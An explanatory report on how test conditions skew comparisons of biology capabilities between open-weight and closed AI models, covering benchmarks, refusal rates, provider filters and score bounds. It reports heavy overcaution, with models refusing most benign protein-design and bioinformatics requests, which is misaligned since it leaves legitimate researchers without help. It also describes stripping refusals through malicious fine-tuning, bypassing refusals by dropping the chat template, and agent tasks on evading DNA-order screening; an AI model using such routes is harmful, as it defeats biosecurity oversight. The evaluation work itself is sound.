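# Comparing the biological capabilities of open and closed AI models when they are tested under different conditions

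## What is being compared when open and closed models are tested on biology?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about laboratory biology, find the fault in a failed experiment and write code that processes DNA sequences. These skills are dual-use, because they help vaccine researchers but could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Evaluators often want to know how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The answer depends a good deal on which version of each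 model they test and how hard they work to get a good score from it.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, without access to its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that can include processing before and after one or more language models, so a closed model's test score reflects the whole procedure.

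Developers can train refusal behaviour into a model's weights (a model-level safeguard) or run a filter or classifier around the model (a system-level safeguard). The provider can switch off a system-level safeguard without changing the model. Developers of leading closed models often use both and also enforce usage policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A blocked request looks much the same to the user either way, but an evaluator can tell which safeguard blocked it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on biology tasks, found a provider-side filter at all four companies. It identified the filters' blocks from traces in the raw logs, such as a stock message or a stop code. It counts these blocks as "API refusals" (an API is the interface through which programs call a model) and refusals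 written by the model as "model refusals".

A downloaded model comes with only its model-level safeguards, which its new owner can remove with further training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that attacks that change a model's weights or internal states work only on open-weight models, and that the provider of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible.

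The capability gap is the difference in biological capability between a closed and an open model. It matters because someone whose request a closed model refuses can download an open one and strip out its refusals. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, describes that step as trivial and low-cost for the open models her team tested. The main thing the person loses by switching is whatever the closed model could have done that the open one cannot. The safeguards on closed models therefore withhold very little from anyone prepared to switch if the gap is close to zero, and more as it widens. Evaluators express the gap in points on a test, in odds of a correct answer or in months of delay.

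### The tests

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) observe in *ABC-Bench* that many widely used biology benchmarks consist of short-answer or multiple-choice questions. These are cheap to run and a program can mark them, though a model can earn some credit by guessing. ProtocolQA is typical, and the version used in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 questions. Its makers took published laboratory protocols, altered or deleted steps, and wrote questions that show the model the bad result and ask it to choose the correction that would fix it.

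Harder tests of laboratory troubleshooting target tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing lab work and papers tend to leave out. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to its co-developer SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks from AI, the test has 322 questions on practical virology, some with images. In the multiple-response format, the model must select every correct statement, so lucky guesses are rare. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test.

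The same test name can refer to different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full VCT but uses only 107, leaving out 172 that need images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses a text-only set of 101. A model that cannot read images can take only the text questions, so its score is not comparable with another model's score on the full test.

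Open-ended tests do not provide answer options. World-Class Biology, also from SecureBio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. The grader checks each free-form answer against a rubric of points it must include and points it must not. Marking at scale requires an automated grader, which introduces its own error. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) judged that their grader needed more rigorous study before anyone could draw firm conclusions about how well it works.

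In an agent task, the model does work on a computer using a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, designing fragments that get past DNA suppliers' order screening, and programming a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. The agent gets a command line, Python and, depending on the task, web search or a robot simulator. A program checks its answers. Liu and colleagues also paid qualified biologists to spend a total of 175 hours on the tasks, and every model tested beat the median biologist. They then tried the robot task in a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the scripts and a human assistant passed back the error messages. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence.

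That laboratory check is unusual, because nearly every other score in this field is a proxy for the help a real person might get from a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that VCT measures risk-relevant knowledge and not end-to-end misuse, and *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses "uplift" only for changes on a benchmark. In an argument relayed by the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Jasper Götting ranks benchmarks above argument from first principles but below uplift studies, in which people attempt real tasks with a model's help. He still defends benchmarks because an evaluator can rerun them on every model, while a well-powered uplift study costs millions and is out of date when the next model ships. A ten-point gap on VCT therefore shows only a difference in VCT performance, and finding out how much it would matter to someone working in a laboratory would cost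 much more.

### The versions of each model

Evaluators can test a closed model in three versions. The released version is the one the public uses, with trained refusals and provider filters both active, and it is the only version most outside researchers can access. In the filters-off version, the provider has disabled the system-level safeguards for the tester without changing the weights. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 this way, and it still declined some tasks. The third is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request and normally keeps in-house.

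Even with the provider's filters off, a model can produce a very different result from its helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a close-to-launch version of one OpenAI model and a helpful-only version that SecureBio calls "railfree", both without the provider's biology filters. On the task of getting DNA past a supplier's screening, the close-to-launch version refused outright, while the helpful-only version set the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

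The field's terminology is loose enough to hide which version of a model was tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that refuses nothing "pre-mitigation" and a model with any safety intervention "post-mitigation". A model that is trained to refuse but has its filters turned off is therefore in the same class as the public product. The paper also found that companies used labels such as "low-refusal" without saying how often the model still refused, and that models still refused in a Meta evaluation described as "without guardrails". An earlier, unguarded model isn't always available to test, because developers may train for usefulness and refusal at the same time. They then have to build a helpful-only version on purpose.

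An open-weight model also comes in three versions, but anyone with the skill and money can make the second and third. The first is the model as released, with whatever refusals its developer trained in. The second is a safeguard-removed model, which someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to gpt-oss through further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its score on a general science test held up. The third version has its refusals removed and is also trained further on biology. OpenAI calls the whole process malicious fine-tuning and uses it to estimate the worst case before release. The team trained gpt-oss on biology problems and on searching the web, in the role of an adversary with expert staff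 and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars.

Three versions on each side make nine possible pairings. Only two pair versions of the same kind. One compares the models as released, and the other compares a helpful-only closed model with an open model whose safeguards have been removed. An open model with extra biology training has no obvious counterpart, because users usually cannot train a closed model in the same way. The closest is a specialist product such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained further from GPT-5.5 for biological research. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI offers it only to vetted organisations and keeps the usual model-level safety training in place.

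Some mismatched comparisons are deliberate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training, and a proprietary model as its provider deploys it. This makes sense for a decision about release, since people will encounter the two models in those forms. Other mismatches come from habit or lack of means. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators designed their practices largely for closed models. Of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, they found one whose testing met the first four approaches they propose, and most met none. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further to test its worst case but did not do the same for rival open models,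 and they say that this underestimates the rivals' worst case.

### How the choice of versions moves the gap

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, including prompts, tools, computing budget, further training and removal of refusals. Elicitation loss is the difference between the best score the model could reach and the score it got in a given test. This loss can be large. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. A poor prompt or a missing tool also lowers the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR on agent tasks in which the choice of elicitation changed results far more than moving from one model version to the next did.

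Write C for the best score the closed model could reach and O for the best score the open model could reach, and write L<sub>C</sub> and L<sub>O</sub> for what each loses in the test. The evaluator sees C − L<sub>C</sub> and O − L<sub>O</sub>, and the difference between them is

(C − L<sub>C</sub>) − (O − L<sub>O</sub>) = (C − O) − L<sub>C</sub> + L<sub>O</sub>

or, in words:

measured gap = true gap − elicitation loss of the closed model + elicitation loss of the open model.

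This is arithmetic and holds for any pair of scores on the same test. In an invented example, the closed model could reach 70 points and the open model 60, so the true gap is 10.

| Versions tested | Closed model: loss | Closed model: score | Open model: loss | Open model: score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed as released; open trained further on biology | 12 | 58 | 2 | 58 | 0 |
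| Closed helpful-only; open as released | 2 | 68 | 12 | 48 | 20 |
| Both as released, with equal losses | 12 | 58 | 12 | 48 | 10 |

The two models are the same in every row. An evaluator who ran the first test would report that open models had caught up, and one who ran the second would report a gap twice its real size. If the closed model had refused a few more questions in the first test, it would have scored below the open model. Refusals could plausibly lower a score this much, since leading models' refusal rates on identical biology prompts range from almost zero to over 90 percent.

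The last row gives the right answer even though both models did badly, because equal losses cancel. A fair comparison therefore needs losses of about the same size, not perfect elicitation, and identical test settings do not guarantee that. SecureBio says its public dashboard of biology scores is fair partly because it runs every evaluation with identical configurations. That removes one kind of difference, but one model may still refuse a prompt that another answers. In ABC-Bench, all the models worked in an agent scaffold on the same tasks, yet the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models refused every attempt at the DNA-screening task, while the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 hardly refused.

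Nobody observes C or O directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a model's score can always be improved further, and so aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. On that reading, the true gap is defined only for a specified actor with specified resources. A novice with a downloaded model and a funded team with its own training cluster face different gaps. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly concludes that a provider's capability test gives a lower bound on what its model can do. A test of an open model also gives a lower bound. But subtracting one lower bound from another does not bound the gap, because the result can be too high or too low, depending on which model the evaluator under-elicited more.

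## When do models refuse biology questions in a test?

If the grader marks refused questions as wrong, each refusal lowers the model's score but doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. A comparison between two models is unaffected only if refusals lower both scores by about the same amount. But models refuse at different rates, and a single model's rate can change by almost 30 percentage points within weeks.

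### Identical prompts, different refusal rates

In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave the same 141 prompts to 19 models for *RefusalBench*. They work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, which, as *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out, sells agentic biology tools and so has a stake in the subject. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and each set repeats one task with a different target protein for each of three tiers, called benign, borderline and dual-use. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target, along with a protocol for designing it. The benign target is a human protein, the borderline target is a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use target is a bacterial toxin from the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. The team also checked that prompts in the three tiers were about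 equally long and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier, so a difference between tiers should come from the target itself.

Each model received every prompt five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. A panel of other language models classified the replies. The strict refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the task or deflect to a different one. It ranged from 0.1 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

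How a model's refusals are distributed across tiers matters as much as the total. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the benign prompts and 82 percent of the dual-use ones, so it would lose few marks on a test of ordinary molecular biology but most of them on a test about select agents. Kimi refused over 90 percent in every tier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the benign prompts, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

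Refusal rates also depend on the task. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. GPT-5.5 refused requests for bioinformatics scripts most often, at 97 percent across all tiers, compared with 57 percent for structure prediction. By choosing the tasks, the writer of a biology test therefore determines, probably unintentionally, which closed model is most affected by refusals.

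A refusal count also misses partial answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of the dual-use prompts and left substantive elements out of its answers to another 64 percent, with explicit caveats. A grader looking for a specific reagent or parameter might well mark many of those answers wrong, and the evaluator could not tell from the refusal rate that they were incomplete. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful the partial answers were.

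### Provider filters and trained refusals

To separate the provider's influence from that of the task, Weidener and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controls for task type and tier. The odds of refusal, meaning the chance that a model refuses divided by the chance that it does not, were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. This does not mean that Anthropic's models refused 21 times as often. On borderline prompts, they refused 93 percent, while the others refused 16.5 percent.

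The uncertainty around the estimate of 21 depends on which replies are treated as independent. Grouping replies by prompt gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 14.6 to 30.3. But replies from the same model also resemble one another, and the regression covers only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. Grouping by model widens the interval to 5.7 to 77.6, which reflects the uncertainty better, as the researchers say. Anthropic's models did refuse more, but the size of the difference is known only roughly.

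Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path rather than its models' weights. They use "access path" to mean everything a request passes through on its way to an answer, including any filter before or after the model. Their main evidence is that 99.8 percent of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy", which they take as a sign of stock refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study's scoring rules automatically assign that code to any reply a content filter blocks, which accounts for part of the uniformity.

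A follow-up experiment supports the claim better. The team gave five of the models 36 of the prompts under four alternative instructions, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. That instruction raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from under 1 percent to 87 percent. The refusal rates of the two Claude models tested changed by no more than 7 points across all the instructions. This means little for Opus 4.7, which already refused 97 percent of prompts and could hardly go higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more informative because it refused 42 percent of the benign prompts both under the standard instruction and when told to refuse when in doubt, as one would expect if a filter screens requests separately from the model. Most of the Claude refusals in this experiment were also flagged as filtered content. However, Sonnet's benign refusals rose to 62 percent when the instruction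 described the user as a credentialed researcher, so the instruction evidently had some effect on whatever was blocking the prompts.

If a filter causes most of the refusals, testers for whom Anthropic turns it off would see a different refusal rate, possibly a much lower one. *RefusalBench* does not measure that rate because its testers used public access.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* comes closer to answering this question because it counts API refusals and model refusals separately. LatchBio, which built it with American Wetware, sells software to biologists and so has a commercial interest in models that refuse legitimate work less often. Its announcement, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, complains that current refusals disrupt legitimate research and quotes a collaborator whose daily experience with frontier AI is "one of frustration". Only two of the 107 tasks are public, and access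 to the rest is restricted.

The tasks are for agents, and most come with data files. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing peptides that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 are invented requests with a hazard hidden in the data. One asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that the protein is a toxin. LatchBio tested ten closed models from four companies in 16 combinations of model and scaffold, and ran each combination three times per task. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7 to 74 percent.

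OpenAI's API filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model refused a further 4 percent after it had begun to reason. Without the filter, GPT-5.5 might refuse anywhere from 4 to 44 percent, because the blocked tasks never reached the model, which might have refused many of them. When LatchBio asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, the filter again blocked 40 percent, but the model rejected another 20 percent, so its own threshold depends on whether it is asked to do a task or judge it.

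Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the ones with a hidden hazard. LatchBio attributes this to filters reacting to surface wording. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", whereas the hazardous ones were written to avoid obvious trigger terms. This is a problem for capability tests because the filters may prevent a closed model from answering a legitimate question phrased in the ordinary language of virology. Agent tests are especially vulnerable because a single refusal partway through a long chain of steps can make the whole task fail.

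### Do open-weight models answer everything?

LatchBio tested only closed models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, is the widest survey that includes open-weight models. Several AI firms helped cover its development costs. It has 542 prompts, written by hand by specialists with doctorates. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 398 of them for general users, 249 because they could contribute to a catastrophe and 149 because they concern dual-use research suitable only for vetted scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though many are borderline. The team ran 52 models ten times on each prompt. It counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, along with any reply that lacked the specific content requested. It did not check whether the answers were correct.

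Refusal rates on prompts that a model should refuse ranged from 5.6 percent for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the highest rate at 47.1 percent, followed by the smaller gpt-oss-20B at 37.1 percent and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 at 33.4 percent.

Most open models therefore refuse few questions, but there are clear exceptions. An evaluator who ran gpt-oss-120B as released on questions like these would lose nearly half the answers to refusals. Some closed models refuse much less often, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which refused about 9 to 12 percent. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120B were compared as released on these prompts, the open model's safeguards would put it at a disadvantage.

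Kimi K2.6 is the odd case. On the public results table for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, its overall refusal rate is 95 percent and DeepSeek V3.2's is 1 percent, although both are open-weight models. If Kimi's refusals came from its weights, they should occur wherever the model runs. But SecureBio found far fewer refusals when it tested K2.6 on 8 June, some weeks after the *RefusalBench* run. Counts in the supplement to *BioTIER* imply that Kimi refused about 74 of the 398 high-risk prompts (19 percent) in at least seven of ten attempts. It answered about 98 percent or more of the harmless ones.

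The two benchmarks use different prompts, so some difference in refusal rates is normal. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused by each model that appears in both. The BioTIER figures for the two open models are calculated from the counts in the supplement.

| Model | Weights | Weidener and colleagues: benign targets | Weidener and colleagues: dual-use targets | Marshall and colleagues: prompts to refuse, first run |
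|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91.5 | 95.3 | about 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.0 | 0.4 | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 76.6 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 32.3 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 57.9 | 87.7 | 67.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 3.8 | 17.0 | 45.5 |

GPT-5.5 refused most of the benign protein-design prompts in one benchmark but, like Kimi, answered nearly all the harmless questions in the other. On dangerous material, though, refusal rates on the two benchmarks differ by at most about 30 points for every model except Kimi, whose rate drops by 76 points.

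This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the refusals were caused by something outside the weights, most likely a filter at the host or a setting in how the host ran the model. Weidener and colleagues reached their models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, and they do not name the host that ran Kimi. They report that all of Anthropic's refusals on a separate set of plainly harmful prompts were filter blocks, but give no such breakdown for Kimi. It is also possible that the host changed something between May and June, or that Kimi in particular reacts to some feature of the protein-design prompts. Running the downloaded weights on one's own machine with the *RefusalBench* prompts would settle whether the model itself refuses them. Until someone does this, the 95 percent figure can safely be applied only to one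 hosted service in May 2026, not to the model in general.

Even when evaluators run an open model on their own machine, its refusals can depend on small technical choices. *Five Things* describes BioRefusalAudit, a hackathon project that Caleb DeLeeuw built in a weekend on a consumer graphics card. He gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google. Gemma refused 65 of them with the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's text, and none without it. Refusals also fell to zero when he capped each reply at 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words. The project was small and covered only five small models, so its exact numbers shouldn't be relied on, but an evaluator who leaves out the template could record an open model as having no safeguards.

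### Safeguards that change between tests

A provider can change a closed model's filters at any time without changing the model's name, while a downloaded set of weights stays the same. Marshall and colleagues observed such changes when, on 2 July 2026, they repeated a test they had first run on four closed models in May, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for high-risk prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed at 95 percent.

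SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the post that announced the benchmark, reports that Gemini's refusal rate rose by almost 30 percent during a three-month project. More precisely, it rose by 28 percentage points between two runs 52 days apart. The cause seems to be outside the model's weights, since API blocks accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July.

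An invented example shows how a change in refusal rate could affect a capability comparison. Suppose a closed model correctly answers 80 percent of the questions it doesn't refuse, and the grader marks refusals as wrong. If the model refuses 45.5 percent of the test in May and 73.5 percent in July, its score falls from 43.6 percent to 21.2 percent. An open model that scores 40 percent both times would trail by about 4 points in May and lead by about 19 in July, although neither model's knowledge had changed. The same calculation with GPT-5.5's figures would make the closed model seem to improve.

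Scores on real tests would usually change less, because few tests consist entirely of questions this dangerous. On the harmless prompts in *BioTIER*, all four models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier results. The distortion should therefore be worst on tests of hazardous knowledge, which people use to judge whether open models have become dangerous. People often compare a new open model with a closed model's score published months earlier, and that score may reflect safeguards the provider has since tightened or relaxed. Changes to a filter would not affect a test run with the filters off, but a developer could still change how often the model itself refuses by retraining it.

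The models that judge the responses also change. When Applied Scientific Intelligence added newer models to its public table, it had to replace two of its three original judge models because they were no longer available. MiniMax M3 refused 22 percent of the prompts under the new panel, while its predecessor, M2.7, had refused 9 percent under the old one. Some of that rise may come from the change in judges. Applied Scientific Intelligence warns about such comparisons in a footnote, but it lists both percentages in the same column.

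## Can a score be corrected for refusals?

A grader can mark a refused question as wrong, leave it out of the score, or treat the answer as unknown and report the range of possible scores. If a model never refuses, all three rules give the same score. If it refuses half the test, the results can differ by tens of points, enough to put the same closed model far behind or far ahead of an open one.

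### Wrong, missing or unknown

Let r be the share of questions a model refuses, and let a be its accuracy on the questions it answers. If refusals count as wrong, the model scores (1 − r)a, which evaluators call its raw score. The raw score is the right measure of how much help the public gets from that version of the model. It understates the model's capability unless the model would have failed every question it refused.

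Leaving refusals out gives the refusal-corrected score, which is simply a. The name promises more than the rule delivers, because the rule assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Write q for the accuracy it would have had on those questions. Its score on the whole test would then have been

full score = (1 − r)a + rq

and the refusal-corrected score misses this by

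a − full score = r(a − q).

The corrected score is too high if the refused questions are harder for the model than the rest, because q is then smaller than a, and too low if they are easier. Either way, the error grows with the refusal rate.

Nobody knows q, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so

(1 − r)a ≤ full score ≤ (1 − r)a + r.

The lower bound is the raw score, and the upper bound assumes that the model would have got every refused question right. The difference between them is the refusal rate, so a model that refuses 30 percent of a test has a range 30 points wide, however well it does on the rest. When two models are compared, the range for the gap between their scores is as wide as their two ranges combined. The closed model's lead could be as small as its lower bound minus the open model's upper bound, or as large as its upper bound minus the open model's lower bound.

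Dropping refused questions can make a score too high or too low, depending on which questions the model refuses. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and a model would get 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right, for a full score of 66 percent. If it refuses 30 hard questions, it gets 57 of the other 70 right, and its corrected score is 81 percent. If it refuses 30 easy questions instead, it gets 39 of 70 right, and its corrected score is 56 percent. Counting all the refusals as wrong or all as right gives bounds of 57 to 87 percent in the first case and 39 to 69 percent in the second. Both ranges contain the true score of 66 percent.

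On real tests, the refused questions are not a random sample. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that most refusals come from provider filters, which seem to react to cues in the prompt. Trained refusals can be just as crude. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), some small open models refused questions about illegal but non-toxic drugs, such as psilocybin, more often than questions about hazardous biology. Questions refused in this way could be easy or hard, so these findings do not show whether the corrected score is too high or too low.

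There is some indirect evidence that refused questions tend to be harder. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. If models also refuse those tasks most often, leaving refused questions out of the score makes it too high. But it is a guess that models refuse them most often, because the finding is about gains, not refusals.

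The same method could estimate q. Other models' answers to a refused question show how hard it is, and the refusing model's answers to other questions indicate how it would probably have done. A simpler remedy is to score two models only on the questions both answered, which is fair to both but measures the gap only on that part of the test. Either approach needs results for each question, and SecureBio publishes only summary statistics so that developers cannot tune their models to particular tasks. Readers of its reports can still calculate the bounds, which require only a score and a refusal rate.

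### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. It gave the later version four question-based tests at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. The model refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its score of 52.0 percent is the same under every rule for scoring refusals. For comparison, the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, and that the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent.

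Two other tests use the same design. One of them, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers standard laboratory methods. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent on it, again without refusing any questions. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score, and it refused more than half of the questions. If refusals were marked wrong, Opus 4 would have scored below 50 percent even with every answer correct, so GPT-5.5 would be ahead.

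The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on pathogens that an expert panel considers especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent and refused 0.1 percent of samples. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher corrected scores. Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of the test, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from below 10 percent to above 96 percent, and its lead is almost no evidence of whether it knows more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. If refusals count as wrong, it would have needed to score 99.5 percent on the questions it answered to match GPT-5.5.

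To warn readers about such cases, SecureBio fades a model's point on the chart when the model refuses more than 25 percent of a test, and adds a warning sign above 90 percent. But refusal rates below 25 percent can also change the ranking. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent and refused 4.9 percent of samples. Three older OpenAI models had higher corrected scores, and each refused about 16 percent, too little for SecureBio to fade their points.

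The table gives each model's score under the three rules, in percent. The corrected scores for the older models come from SecureBio, and the bounds are calculated from the formula. GPT-5.5 has two rows because SecureBio does not say whether the model's 53.2 percent score is raw or corrected.

| Model | Refused | Refusals wrong (lower bound) | Refusals left out | Refusals all right (upper bound) |
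|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16 | 53.1 | 63.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2 is raw | 4.9 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2 is corrected | 4.9 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 55.5 |

GPT-5.4 scores 1 to 4 points higher than GPT-5.5 if refusals are excluded, but 3 to 5 points lower if they count as wrong. GPT-5.2 also leads GPT-5.5 under the first method and trails it under the second. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 7 to 10 points when refusals are excluded. When they count as wrong, it either ties with GPT-5.5 or leads by about 2.5 points, depending on which GPT-5.5 row is correct. GPT-5.5's whole range lies inside GPT-5.4's, so nobody can tell from these figures which of the two could answer more of the questions correctly.

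The 53.2 percent figure is more likely to be the raw score. SecureBio calls the score the second highest of any frontier model it had tested, but then names three models that do better "with refusal-corrected scoring". The second-place ranking must therefore use a different scoring method, presumably raw scoring. This evidence is not conclusive, because a raw score of 50.6 percent would also have come second to GPT-5.2 Pro among these four models.

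A later figure doesn't settle the matter. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio reported that the model scored 68 percent on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That would put GPT-5.5 at about 59 percent, slightly above its upper bound in either row of the table. Refusals alone can hardly explain the difference, so the 59 percent probably comes from another version of the model or another way of running the test.

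OpenAI's safety classifiers may also have affected the comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. SecureBio cautions that, in a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.4's refusal rate includes blocks by these classifiers, which were off for GPT-5.5. If the classifiers were also on only for GPT-5.4 in World-Class Biology, they caused some of its 16 percent refusal rate there.

### Open-weight models against the bounds

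Most open-weight models rarely refuse, so their scores are nearly the same under any rule for scoring refusals. Almost all the uncertainty in a comparison therefore comes from the closed model. The table shows how large this uncertainty can be on one task from ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues' set of agent tasks. The task is to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence. Scores are percentages of full marks, and the bounds are calculated from the corrected scores and refusal rates that Liu and colleagues report.

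| Model | Weights | Refused | Refusals wrong (lower bound) | Refusals left out | Refusals all right (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 58 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 28 | 66 | 91 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 50 | 35 | 70 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5 | open | 0 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 1 | 74 | 75 | 75 |

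Claude Opus 4.6 leads the open-weight Qwen3.5 by 24 points when refusals are left out, but trails it by 34 when they are marked as wrong. Leaving out refusals does not always put the closed model ahead, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still trails Qwen3.5 by 6 points on the samples it answered.

On this task, though, the corrected scores can be trusted more than usual. The samples are variations on a single task, with a slightly different prompt or DNA sequence, so a refused sample is probably about as hard as an answered one. The same can't be assumed of a question test that covers many topics. GPT-5.4 earned 91 percent of the marks on the samples it attempted. For Qwen to be ahead, GPT-5.4 would have had to earn less than about 37 percent on the near-identical samples it refused, which seems unlikely. Opus 4.6 earned full marks on the samples it answered, and would have had to earn less than about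 59 percent on those it refused for Qwen to be ahead.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the cleanest comparison because it refused nothing, so its 18-point lead over Qwen needs no correction. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about whether open models have caught up with closed ones by testing a capable closed model that answers, even if a stronger one refuses.

A score can't be corrected if the model refuses every sample. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so on the task of getting DNA past suppliers' order screening, so they have no corrected scores and their bounds run from 0 to 100 percent. Qwen scored 57 percent and Gemini 78 percent. The claim that every model beat the median biologist can therefore hold here only for the models that attempted the task. Bryce Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's benchmarks, more carefully limits the claim to "at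 least those that don't refuse".

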